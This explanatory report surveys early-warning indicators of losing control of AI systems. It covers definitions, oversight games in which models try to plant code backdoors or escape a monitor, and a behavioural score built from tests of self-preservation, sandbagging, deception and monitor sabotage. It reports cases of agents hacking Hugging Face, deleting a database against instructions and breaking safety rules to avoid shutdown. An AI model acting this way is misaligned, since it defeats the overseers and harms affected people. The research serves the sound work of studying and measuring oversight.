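# Early-warning indicators of loss of control in advanced AI systems

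## What loss of control is and how to state its boundary

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer prevent, stop or reverse what an AI system does outside its authorised scope. The worry dates back to at least 1965, when the mathematician Irving J. Good wrote that the first "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people ever needed to make, so long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. It became a practical concern when developers began to run language models as agents, programs that plan long tasks and use software tools to carry them out with little supervision. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without a person directing the individual steps.

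An early-warning indicator of loss of control is a quantity that people can measure now and that changes before they lose control of an AI system. Anyone building one has to define the boundary it warns of, which is the set of conditions past which human oversight no longer works in time. The margin is the measured distance between present conditions and that boundary, and the lead time is the time between a warning and crossing the boundary. Nobody can calculate either without first defining the boundary, and published definitions put it in quite different places.

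### Definitions and grades

For *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025) read 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, of which only 12 described the outcome concretely enough for anyone to estimate its cost. They ranked these by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun), and drew three grades from the result. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very expensive, to contain. Strict loss of control is maximal and permanent, as in human extinction.

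Stix and colleagues draw the line between deviation and bounded loss at a cost of about $1.4 billion. In a 2011 risk assessment, the US Department of Homeland Security treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more, and Stix and colleagues adjusted that threshold for inflation. They don't claim the figure is exact, but the bigger problem for early warning is that nobody knows the cost of an event until afterwards. They also had no separate estimate of persistence, so they used the same dollar figure for both axes of their chart. As a result, the chart gives no independent information about how hard an event is to interrupt, which is what an overseer most needs to know. The least costly of the 12 scenarios comes to about $30 billion, so the chart has no cases in the lowest grade.

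Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, put the boundary in the operator's abilities. On their definition an AI system has diverged from its authorised constraints so far that the operator can no longer prevent or constrain unwanted outcomes, or return the system to an earlier safe state. They set no threshold of damage. A cheap failure qualifies if the operator could not have stopped it, and an expensive one does not if the operator could. This suits an indicator better, because people can test an ability before anything has gone wrong. (IST's scale of warning levels, from 0 to 5, is a separate device for sorting incidents.)

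Definitions also differ on whether loss of control must be lasting. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report of 2025 required that systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Stix and colleagues apply both definitions to a real case, in which a coding agent wiped a production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. The incident fits the Code's definition but not the Safety Report's, because people regained control easily.

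*The Missing Boundary* (2026) defines loss of control for laboratory work in a way that a program can check. A run counts as loss of control if the agent ever executes an action its operator has not authorised, the action changes the externally observable state, and no prevention mechanism interrupts the change. Considering a forbidden action does not count, nor does a blocked attempt. The label can therefore be assigned from auditable records without guessing the agent's intent, but it also covers trivial effects and can only be applied once the effect exists.

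Whether the Hugging Face attack counts as loss of control depends on the definition. Hindustan Times reported in November 2026 that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, counts it among "significant loss of control events" already under way, because the agents also took over part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. It also counts as loss of control under the definition in *The Missing Boundary*. Under Apollo's grades, it is a deviation unless it cost more than $1.4 billion. Under the Safety Report's 2025 wording, it was not loss of control, because people contained it.

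### Two international judgements of present systems

The two international assessments published in 2026 differ in the same way. The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in February, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a lasting loss of control, though they were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, published its preliminary report on 1 July. It wrote that reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous systems are lacking, that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. The panel noted that systems have broken safety instructions in laboratory settings to avoid shutdown. Its co-chair,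 Maria Ressa, told reporters that "control is not guaranteed", according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

These judgements are compatible because one concerns what the systems can do and the other what their overseers can assure. A system may be too weak to escape for good while its operators still have no dependable way of stopping it. The judgements are not fully independent, as Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel. Both predate the Hugging Face attack, on which the panel issued a brief in September. In it, the panel used "loss of control" to mean that people have no reliable way to steer, limit or halt an AI system acting on its own. It found that halting this incident gives no assurance about more capable agents. It did not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss, so neither body supplies a margin. A margin is desirable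 because, as the panel noted, policymakers need evidence to act, and by the time they have it, it may be too late.

### A boundary that can be tested

A usable boundary must let an operator determine which side of it a particular deployment is on. The clearest proposal is *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review addressed to defence organisations. Its test is whether accountable people can prevent, interrupt or contain a consequential action outside the system's authorised scope within the time available. The article reports no trial of the test, but each step can be timed. The total time needed to detect the problem, decide what to do, deliver the intervention and confirm that it worked must be shorter than the time before unacceptable harm. No single time limit fits every deployment, because a hazardous industrial command and an administrative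 recommendation leave very different amounts of time to intervene.

The confirming step is easy to neglect. The article gives the hypothetical example of a military logistics system whose operator suspends its authority to redirect shipments. The main interface confirms the order, but the operator has no control because a delegated software agent keeps issuing changes through another service. The article therefore adds a third verdict to control and its failure. Control is unverified when the records are missing or unreliable, and the article recommends that the operator then reduce the system's permissions until better evidence arrives.

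Measuring detection time does not capture every way detection can fail. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies a hazard analysis from safety engineering to AI oversight and groups about 250 ways of failing into about 30 types. In one type, the overseer observes the system accurately but works from a list of threats that omits the harm under way. In another, the overseer has stopped checking because the system has a good record. In such cases, detection takes as long as the damage takes to become obvious.

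A record of obedience does not establish control either. Carey and Everitt, in *Human Control* (2023), make control depend on whether the agent would still obey if the person changed their mind. A perfect record is no evidence of this if the agent was only ever told to do what it would have done anyway. Operators therefore have to test for control by ordering the agent to stop during tasks it would otherwise finish, and measuring how long it takes to respond.

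### The viability kernel and the point of no return

The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed viability theory for systems that must stay within limits. Let K be the set of acceptable states, and let the state x change according to dx/dt = f(x, u), where u is the controller's action. The viability kernel of K is the set of starting states from which at least one course of action keeps x inside K indefinitely. From a state in K but outside the kernel, every course of action leads out of K in finite time.

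A car heading for a wall shows the difference. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that can slow it by 5 metres per second each second, it needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. At 30 metres from the wall, the car is undamaged and every instrument reads normally, but it passed the point of no return 10 metres earlier and braking can no longer prevent the crash.

Oversight of an AI agent has the same structure. Suppose a company's agent can order payments, which become irreversible 30 minutes after the order. The only way to halt a payment is to revoke the agent's access. This takes 45 minutes because the revocation has to reach every process holding the agent's credentials. At 14:00 the agent orders a payment nobody authorised, and an operator notices at once. The money leaves the account at 14:30, but the revocation doesn't take effect until 14:45. The margin is 30 − 45 = −15 minutes, so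 the company had already lost control of that payment at 14:00, even though the money was still in the account.

If the company cut revocation to 20 minutes, the margin would be +10 minutes, and a 15-minute delay in noticing would reduce it to −5. Averages mislead here too. If revocation took 20 minutes in 19 cases out of 20 and 45 minutes in the other, the mean would be about 21 minutes, which looks safe, but one payment in 20 would still get through. The company could instead require approval before any payment starts, so that it intervenes before 14:00. Otherwise, it needs a warning by 13:45, and an indicator that warns later is no use.

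Aubin's definition is met if at least one course of action would preserve control. But an overseer who doesn't know what an agent will do next needs a response that works whatever the agent does. Viability theorists call the set of states where such a response exists the discriminating kernel, and it is never larger than the ordinary viability kernel. The states in the viability kernel but outside the discriminating kernel can reasonably be read as what Apollo Research calls a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has enough capability, resources and permissions for a single malfunction to set off a bounded or strict loss of control. In these states, people have not yet lost control and could keep it, but only if the malfunction never occurs.

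Aircraft engineers can compute similar boundaries. *Loss of Control Prevention of an Agile Aircraft* (2024) defines the limit as the range of turning moments that the control surfaces can produce. A manoeuvre that demands a moment outside this range starts a departure from stable flight, after which the control deflections grow until they saturate. A limiter that keeps the demand within the range prevents the departure. Engineers can compute this limit because they have equations for the aircraft. Nobody has the function f for a language-model agent, or an agreed list of the variables that make up x. The payment example uses only two durations, and nobody can yet draw an agent's kernel for problems much larger than that.

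### Nayebi's loss-of-control meter

A single payment is a sudden case. Oversight can also wear away over many steps, and Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives this gradual process a formula. His setting is a game of repeated rounds in which an assistant may act, wait for a person's approval or shut down. He adds a meter L, running from 0 (full control) to 1 (none), which changes with each action a:

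L(t+1) = min{1, L(t) + η(a) + ξ(t)}

Here η(a) is a drift between 0 and 1 that the designer assigns to each kind of action according to its risk, and ξ is bounded noise that averages zero. Suppose a designer assigns a drift of 0.001 to a database query and 0.2 to a change to access rules. Without noise, a hundred queries and four rule changes raise the meter from 0 to 0.9, and a fifth rule change raises it to its maximum.

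Nayebi requires that no action raise the meter's expected value above what it would be if the agent did nothing. Drift is never negative, so if doing nothing has zero drift, an agent below the ceiling can meet this requirement only by avoiding every action to which its designer has assigned any risk. He then proves that, provided the assistant never lies, acts without approval or takes an irreversible step, the probability that the meter exceeds a level λ at any time in T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/2T). This guarantee is weak, since for λ close to 1 the bound is 0.61 for one round, 0.95 for ten and 0.995 for a hundred. It also doesn't cover runs in which the assistant lies or acts without approval, which are the ones an overseer fears.

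The formula also assumes that drift depends only on the action, so reading a file adds the same drift before and after the agent has obtained an administrator's password. It assumes that nothing the overseers do lowers the meter, although in practice they can withdraw permissions or respond faster. The main gap is that nobody observes L, and the meter only adds up the drifts that the designer supplies.

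Measuring L would require tying it to something countable, most obviously the share of stop drills in which the stop fails to take effect before the deadline. The drift of an action, η, is then the rise in that share after the agent has taken the action. If 2% of drills fail before an agent receives a new credential and 7% fail afterwards, η is 0.05. Distinguishing those two rates at the usual 5% significance and 80% power takes roughly 270 drills in each condition, for one action in one deployment. That is feasible for a handful of high-risk permissions, but not for the full range of things an agent can do.

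### Three families of indicator

Any proposed early-warning indicator needs a baseline (readings from a condition people accept as normal), a direction in which it moves as danger grows, and a lead time. The candidates fall into three families, which have trouble with different requirements.

Some indicators directly measure the margin, or distance to the boundary, such as the spare minutes between response and deadline, or the gap between what a system can do and what its overseers can check. The baseline is the margin in a configuration that passed its drills, and danger increases as the margin approaches zero. Lead time is the margin divided by the rate at which it shrinks. For example, a margin of 15 minutes that shrinks by 3 minutes a month leaves five months if the trend holds, though this calculation has its own difficulties. Measuring the margin also requires someone to have located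 the boundary.

Measures of weakening stability do not require that knowledge. Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach certain kinds of instability, a pattern known as critical slowing down. An observer can track the recovery rate, or the correlation between each measurement and the next, without a model of the system. Ecologists have used such signals for years, and *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) applies them to drones. The baseline is the healthy system's recovery rate, and the warning is a sustained fall below it. The fall suggests that the system is closer to a boundary, but not when it will cross. The method also works only when the system approaches the boundary gradually. An agent that receives one new permission can cross in a single step, so its earlier recovery rates would not have given warning of the payment at 14:00.

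Precursors are smaller failures of the kind that could lead to loss of control, such as an unauthorised action that somebody contained. IST's seven indicators belong here, though Tkeshelashvili and colleagues use "indicator" for a behaviour to watch for and "indication" for a documented case of it. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* matches the Hugging Face attack to two of the seven, unauthorised resource acquisition and goal misgeneralisation (the competent pursuit of an objective nobody intended). A baseline for precursors needs a denominator and fixed conditions. According to Eurasia Review, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs (8%) of a cyber evaluation. That rate applies to runs with internet access deliberately enabled and the developers' safety classifiers switched off. A rising rate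 under constant conditions would be the warning sign. Lead time is harder to estimate for precursors than for either of the other families, because estimating how long small failures precede a large one requires a record of large ones.

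## Measuring the capability gap between a system and its overseers

An overseer who can respond in time may still fail if the system is better at hiding problems than the overseer is at finding them. This is more likely when developers use a weaker AI model they trust to monitor a stronger one they don't, which researchers call scalable oversight. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) measures the gap between the two models by the probability that the weaker one succeeds at oversight.

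### Oversight as a game

Engels and colleagues treat oversight as a two-player game. One model, the Houdini, tries to do something that the other, the Guard, is supposed to prevent, and one of them wins each game. They pair each model as Guard with each model as Houdini and record how often the Guard wins.

They then convert these win rates into Elo ratings, a system devised for chess in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. Each model gets one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. If E_G is the Guard's rating and E_H the Houdini's, the Guard's predicted probability of winning is

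p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

The fitting procedure picks the ratings whose predictions come closest to the observed win rates. A Guard rated the same as the Houdini wins half its games. A Guard rated 100 points lower wins 36%, one rated 200 points lower wins 24%, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9%.

Systems that do not exist yet cannot be tested in these games, so Engels and colleagues also predict the ratings from general capability. They approximate general capability with scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. These scores are also Elo ratings, so this section uses "general Elo" for the Arena score and "domain Elo" for skill in one role of one oversight game. The 9% figure is for a domain gap of 400. A general gap of 400 may produce a larger or smaller domain gap, depending on how much general capability helps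 in that game.

### The two plateaus

Engels and colleagues relate domain Elo to general capability with a three-part line. Below some level of general capability, g1, a model cannot play the game, so a little more capability makes no difference. Between g1 and a higher level, g2, domain Elo rises by α points for every general point. Above g2, the line is flat because the model has nothing left to learn about the game, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw.

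They tested this shape with a simple version of Nim. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then bringing the count to 6, 11, 16 and 21. Each language model wrote a program to play the game, and the programs played one another. Their ratings were flat among the weakest models, rose with capability, and levelled off once models found the winning strategy. The fit was worse for weaker models, possibly because Arena scores partly reflect which answers people like.

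This is an easy test to pass because Nim has a perfect strategy, so the ratings had to level off somewhere. Nobody knows of a perfect strategy for overseeing an AI agent or for evading oversight, so ratings for those tasks are not guaranteed to level off.

### Mafia, Debate, Backdoor Code and Wargames

Engels and colleagues ran their four oversight games mostly between February and April 2025. They used 14 models, with Arena scores from 1103 (Llama 3.2 3B) to 1377 (ChatGPT-4o), though one model was missing from Debate and another from Wargames.

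In Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) try to identify a sixth player who is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, two Houdinis argue for opposite answers to a question, and a Guard judges which is right.

Backdoor Code starts from 225 Python programs written for competition problems. The Houdini has to alter a program so that it still passes its original tests but gives a wrong answer on one input that the Houdini chooses. It gets up to five attempts. If one works, the Guard inspects the code five times and the majority verdict counts. In the procedure Engels and colleagues describe, every program that reaches the Guard contains a backdoor, so a Guard that called all code suspicious would win every time, even though a real reviewer who did that would be useless.

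Wargames is a role-play about a fictional company close to building human-level AI. One model, the Houdini, plays the company's AI, which tries to escape, and another, the Guard, plays its monitor. In each of five simulated months, both submit five actions to a narrator, which decides what happens and, at the end, whether the AI escaped. The narrator is always Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each pair of models played 50 times.

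The researchers plot the fitted slopes without listing their values, but the directions are clear:

| Game | Guard's domain Elo as general Elo rises | Houdini's domain Elo as general Elo rises | Estimated oversight success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises more steeply | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises | Rises more steeply | 10.0% |
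| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

Debate and Wargames have similar slopes but very different success rates, because the outcome also depends on how high each line starts. The Debate result also varies by dataset. The table shows the result for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Two other datasets gave a similar pattern, but on a fourth, BoolQ, greater capability helped neither side much.

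In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Working backdoors from stronger models were no more likely to get past the Guard than those from weaker models. The steep slope for this game therefore reflects programming skill rather than growing skill at deception.

### Nested oversight

The success rates in the table are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. A step is more likely to succeed when the capability gap is smaller, but every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply.

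Engels and colleagues work out the simplest case, in which one general point adds one domain point in both roles. Let D be the general gap between the first Guard and the final system, and n the number of steps. Let b be the Houdini's domain advantage over a Guard with the same general score, which is negative if the Guard has the advantage. Each step then has a domain gap of b + D/n, and the probability that the whole chain holds is

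P = [1 + 10^((b + D/n)/400)]^(−n)

Suppose D is 800 and Guards have an advantage of 400 points, so b = −400. Overseeing the final system directly then means a domain gap of 400 and a 9% chance of success. With one intermediate model, there are two steps, each with a 50% chance of success, so both succeed 25% of the time. With four steps, each succeeds 76% of the time, which raises the overall chance to 33%. A fifth step lowers the overall chance slightly.

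Without the Guards' advantage, nesting lowers the success rate across the same 800 points from 1% with direct oversight to 0.8% with two steps. Engels and colleagues show that a single step is always best when the slopes are equal and the Guard has no advantage. When the Guard's advantage is very large, the best number of steps approaches one for every 174 points of general gap, or about nine for a gap of 1,500. Extra steps also don't help once the Guard's skill has reached its upper plateau, because a stronger intermediate model would be no better as an overseer.

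This analysis treats the steps as independent. In practice, a model that got past its Guard would become the Guard at the next step and could let the next model through. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between steps could compound errors or reduce them, but their games test only single steps.

### From a gap to a margin

To use the gap as an indicator, an operator first has to choose the lowest acceptable success rate, which depends on how often the contest recurs. If contests are independent and any failure would be permanent, a Guard that wins 90% of the time has less than an even chance of still being in control after seven contests. A Guard that wins 99% of the time reaches that point after 69. Engels and colleagues call the probability that a powerful system escapes control the "Compton constant", after the physicist Arthur Compton, who is said to have estimated the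 chance that the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

Suppose a company accepts a 90% success rate for its Guard. By the Elo formula, the Guard's domain rating must be at least 382 points above the Houdini's. Suppose also that, in the company's own tests, the Guard is 500 points ahead of a Houdini with the same general score, and that the Houdini gains one domain point for each general point. The Guard's lead falls to 382 when the system is 500 − 382 = 118 general points stronger than the Guard. If the system is 60 points stronger today, the margin is 118 − 60 = 58 points, and the Guard's current success rate is about 93%.

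The margin is sensitive to the slope. If the Houdini gained two domain points for each general point, the limit would be 59 and the margin −1. The margin is even more sensitive to the required success rate. At 99%, the Guard would need a lead of 798 points, so it would have to be 298 general points *stronger* than the system it oversees. For any required rate above 50%, the Guard must be better at the oversight game, even if it is the weaker model overall.

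Sampling error can also exceed a margin of 58 points. Each pair in Wargames played 50 games. If a Guard won 45 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 79% to 96%, which is a lead of about 226 to 537 points in domain Elo. Fitting all the pairs together narrows the range if the Elo formula describes them well. The company would have to repeat the fit whenever it replaced the Guard.

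### How well the measure holds up

Some evidence supports the idea that oversight fails as the capability gap widens. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which weak language models could judge strong ones in some conditions, but not once the gap became too large. It is less clear whether the specific numbers from small games apply to real supervision.

The Houdinis were ordinary models prompted to misbehave. Engels and colleagues would have preferred models trained to be adversarial, but they could not retrain many of the proprietary ones. Most of the backdoors were in a single file and would often have been obvious to a human reviewer. Describing an escape to a narrator is also very different from carrying one out. The researchers say the win probability would estimate loss-of-control risk only in more realistic settings. Even then, it would not account for time. A Guard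 that spots every unauthorised payment half an hour too late has a perfect win rate but stops none of them, so an operator also needs to know the time margin.

A single capability score also misses much of what makes an overseer effective. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) tested nine language-model monitors on whether an assistant had leaked one customer's data to another. More capable monitors did not come detectably closer to the best achievable score, though a sample of nine could only have revealed a large effect. In the most obvious cases, such as a blood type given as a delivery address, telling the monitors what to check closed more than half of their shortfall. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) points out that a capable monitor may also lack the logs or the view of an agent's tool calls that it needs.

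The oversight procedure can matter as much as the capabilities of the models involved. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had stronger models advise a weaker judge on expert-level questions. In a standard debate, where each adviser had to defend its first answer, the judge was right 49.2% of the time, about what guessing between the two answers would give. When the advisers could change their minds and work towards agreement, accuracy rose to 62.1%. A company could therefore widen its margin by changing the procedure, without a better Guard. However, Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are honest, and an overseer of an untrusted system cannot assume that.

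The measure is weakest when extended to stronger models. The 14 models spanned 274 Arena points, so no pair was 400 points apart and all four success rates at that gap are extrapolations. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis won little more than half their games against the weakest Guards. The 10% estimate depends on the Houdini line continuing to rise beyond the models tested.

The flat lines are harder to trust than the rising ones because they have two possible explanations. In the two-plateau model, a Houdini's rating is flat above g2, where it has nothing left to gain, and also below g1, where it is too weak for extra capability to help. The Wargames data can't show which plateau a flat line represents. Engels and colleagues suggest that stronger Houdinis may not win more because models of all strengths used roughly similar strategies. But models that were still too weak to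 find a better strategy would also do this. If that is what happened, the line would start to rise at some unknown level of capability, and a margin calculated from the flat part would not predict the rise.

Testing newer models could settle some of this, but there is no known rerun of the four games. Papers from 2026 cite the curves but address other problems. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) finds that such curves lack a theory of how to allocate oversight and offers one, while *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) develops a method for supervising agents in deployment. As a first check that requires no new games, someone could fit the lines to the 11 models with Arena scores below 1300 and see how well they predict the results of the three models above 1300.

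## Combining behavioural tests into one risk score

The oversight games measure how well a Guard copes with a model prompted to misbehave. They don't measure whether the model would misbehave without that prompt, and a model that wouldn't may be safe even under a weak overseer. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure a model's inclination to misbehave, what it can do, and how well it gets past a monitor. They multiply the three results into a loss-of-control score from 0 to 1, which they present as a measure of how close the model is to the conditions under which people could lose control of it.

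The three-part division has precedents. The criminologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson argued in 1979 that a crime occurs when a motivated offender meets a suitable target that nobody capable is guarding. Huang and colleagues note that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and the developer Anthropic both framed AI risk in 2026 as a combination of means, motive and opportunity. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without people knowing (*Progress Report*, 2026).

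Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers eight routes from sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 to a catastrophe. For each route, Anthropic rates in words how much protection comes from the model's lack of inclination and how much from monitoring. It rates lack of inclination as strong protection against deliberate underperformance on safety research, and monitoring as weak. It rates both as moderate protection against a few well-chosen acts of sabotage. Anthropic calls its findings on alignment, capability and safeguards "load-bearing", because a large change in any of them could raise the risk substantially. It judges the overall risk of catastrophic sabotage to be very low but not negligible, and does not combine its ratings into a number.

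### The 13 aspects and 29 tasks

Huang and colleagues divide the three factors into 13 aspects. They took some of their 29 tasks unchanged from existing benchmarks, adapted others and wrote the rest.

| Factor | Aspect | What the tasks measure |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned motive | Curiosity | Asking for missing information; exploring unknown material at a cost to safety |
| | Self-preservation | Refusing missions that endanger the model; reversing a settled choice once it threatens the model's survival |
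| | Power-seeking | Choosing power when no task calls for it; planning to gather resources or authority during a task |
| | Pro-AI bias | Choosing an AI over an equally competent person; preferring AI-written text when the author is hidden |
| | Sycophancy | Giving up a correct answer under pressure; endorsing biased reasoning or harmful conduct |
| Harm-enabling capability | Autonomy | Completing the steps of self-replication; fixing real software faults |
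| | Cyber capability | Security knowledge; hacking puzzles; working exploits |
| | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Hazardous knowledge; interpreting experiments; planning procedures |
| Monitoring evasion | Situational awareness | Recognising the current stage of development; recognising a monitor |
| | Sandbagging | Scoring lower when observed, or when a high score would prevent release |
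| | Deception | Misleading users; disguising harmful requests; explaining away a risky action |
| | Persuasion | Talking another model into a false belief or a harmful request |
| | Sabotage | Interfering with a monitor, or with the information it receives |

Each motive has one task that tests for it fairly directly and another that embeds it in a situation. In the second self-preservation task, for example, the researchers find dilemmas on which a model always gives the same answer. They then make that answer threaten the model's survival and count how often the model switches. Only seven of the 29 tasks give the model tools and a contained computer environment to use them in. All ten motive tasks are question-and-answer tests, so the motive score reflects how a model answers questions about such situations, not how it acts in them.

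A high score on some tasks does not necessarily indicate danger. A model's curiosity score rises when it asks a clarifying question about an ambiguous request, which is usually what the user would want. On the pro-AI bias task, a model that chose at random between an AI and an equally competent person would favour the AI half the time and score 0.5. Many of the models scored around or above 0.5, so part of their score may not reflect bias.

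### Multiplying the factors

Every task gives a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning greater risk. Huang and colleagues average the tasks within each aspect and then the aspects within each factor. If M is the resulting score for motive, C for capability and E for evasion, the loss-of-control score is

LoC = M × C × E

A model that scores 0.5 for motive, 0.8 for capability and 0.2 for evasion has a loss-of-control score of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.08. If its evasion score doubles to 0.4, the overall score doubles to 0.16, whereas an average of the three factors rises only from 0.50 to 0.57. If evasion falls to zero, the overall score is also zero, but the average is still 0.43.

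The formula multiplies the three factors because, on this view, loss of control requires all of them at once. A capable model with bad aims remains controllable if it can't get past its monitors, and an evasive model with few capabilities can do only limited harm. Multiplying also gives a higher score to a model with no weak factor. A model that scored 0.5 on every factor would have the same average as the model in the example, but a loss-of-control score of 0.125 instead of 0.08.

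Multiplying scores only makes sense if zero means the factor is absent, which isn't true for several of the tasks. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses at random scores about 0.25. If two models score 0.50 and 0.75, the second looks 1.5 times as capable as the first, but twice as capable once we subtract 0.25 from both. Subtracting the same amount from every model's capability score wouldn't change their ranking if the factors are averaged, but could change it if they are multiplied.

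Averaging within each factor also conflicts with the reasoning for multiplying the factors together. One strong motive is enough to make a model dangerous, and one working method of evasion is enough to defeat a monitor. But a model that scores 0.9 for self-preservation and 0.1 for each of the other four motives gets a motive score of 0.26, the same as a model that scores 0.26 on all five.

The 13 models scored between 0.06 and 0.17, which Huang and colleagues describe as below a substantial level. The scores are low partly because each is the product of three fractions. For example, a model that scored 0.55 on every factor would get only 0.17. Nobody knows what score corresponds to the boundary, so the score doesn't show how far a model is from it, and an operator would still have to decide which score should trigger an alarm.

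### The 400 test cases

Huang and colleagues built 20 scenarios in four domains to test whether the score predicts anything. In autonomous misevolution, an agent extends its own abilities or access beyond what it is allowed. In malicious competition, it undermines other programs. In covert scheming, it pursues a hidden aim behind work that looks compliant. In cooperative subversion, it enlists other AI systems to get around a restriction. Each scenario has 20 versions that differ only in surface details, for a total of 400 cases.

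Each scenario combines one aspect from each of three factors, and its predicted risk is the product of the model's scores on those aspects. In one scenario, an agent has to train a classifier on a machine that is short of memory and already running another program. The risk is that the agent shuts down the other program and passes this off to the monitor as routine. The predicted risk is therefore the product of the model's scores for self-preservation, cyber capability and deception.

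A case counts as a failure only if the agent carries out the specified dangerous behaviour and the monitor misses it. The monitor is GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. The same model also judges whether the dangerous behaviour took place, but in that role it is given the kinds of action to look for and can inspect the agent's environment.

Across the 13 models, the correlation between the overall score and the average failure rate was r = 0.84, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Across the 260 pairs of one model with one scenario, it was 0.57. Within single domains, it ranged from 0.51 for autonomous misevolution to 0.64 for cooperative subversion. A straight line accounts for about 71% of the variation (r²) across models but only 32% across pairs. Some of this drop is sampling noise, because each pair has only 20 cases. If a model fails six of them, its true failure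 rate could plausibly be from 15% to 52%.

Thirteen models are also a small sample. The Fisher transformation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.54 to 0.95 for the correlation of 0.84. That calculation treats the models as independent, but five of the 13 are versions of Alibaba's Qwen and two come from DeepSeek. Related models share training data and methods, so they are likely to have similar scores and failure rates. If the 13 carried only as much information as eight independent models, one for each company, the interval would widen to about 0.33 to 0.97.

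The score also gave some indication of which scenarios were riskiest for a particular model. Across the 20 scenarios, the correlation was 0.81 for Kimi-k2.5 and 0.82 for GLM-4.7, which Huang and colleagues present as representative systems. They report that four models had positive correlations within every domain, but each of these correlations is based on only five scenarios. With so few scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for even a correlation of 0.8 includes zero.

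### Differences between models

GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro performed similarly on the capability tasks, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often in the scenarios, a difference that a ranking by capability alone would not have shown. Huang and colleagues attribute this difference to monitoring evasion. The comparison can't confirm their explanation, because the two models come from different companies and differ in many ways besides evasion.

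Most of the models could recognise monitoring, and they differed more in whether they acted against it. Situational awareness averaged 0.71, compared with 0.18 for sandbagging and 0.21 for sabotage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had strong situational awareness but was much less likely than Gemini 3 Pro to act on it. The formula nevertheless gives situational awareness the same weight as sabotage, so it can raise a model's overall score even though none of the 20 validation scenarios tested it as a cause of failure.

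Huang and colleagues also ran three of the Qwen models with and without extended reasoning. Reasoning raised their motive scores by 18% to 33%, and one model's score went from 0.29 to 0.39. The increase was largest for pro-AI bias. Reasoning also generally improved capability, especially autonomy. These increases multiply under the formula, so a 33% rise in motive and a 10% rise in capability would raise the overall score by 46%. This comparison is cleaner than the one between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro because it compares each model with itself, though all three models belong to one family.

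### Using the scores to reduce failures

If the factors cause the failures, lowering one of them should lower the failure rate. Huang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-27B. They didn't try to lower capability, because current methods can't remove dangerous knowledge without making the model less useful. For each of the five motives, they prepared about 1,000 training examples, separate from the 400 test cases. They then compared three ways of using these examples, with roughly equal total training.

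| Training | Average failure rate | Average on five general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 86.24 |
| Highest-scoring motive only | 0.28 | 85.18 |
| Three motives with scores above 0.3 | 0.25 | 85.73 |
| All five motives | 0.25 | 83.49 |

Training on the three highest motives (self-preservation, pro-AI bias and sycophancy) reduced failures as much as training on all five, and lowered general ability less. But some of the differences in ability are small. On AIME 2026, a set of 30 competition problems, the drop from 96.67 to 93.33 after training on all five motives is a difference of one problem.

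The researchers also told the monitor which forms of evasion the model was best at, in this case deception and persuasion. The untrained model's overall failure rate fell from 0.32 to 0.30, about eight cases in 400. Its failure rate fell from 0.48 to 0.37 in malicious competition and from 0.22 to 0.17 in cooperative subversion. With 100 cases in each domain, these figures imply that failures in the other two domains rose by about four percentage points on average. This could be noise, or the warning may have made the monitor less sensitive to other forms of evasion. Combining the informed monitor with training on the three motives reduced the overall rate to 0.22.

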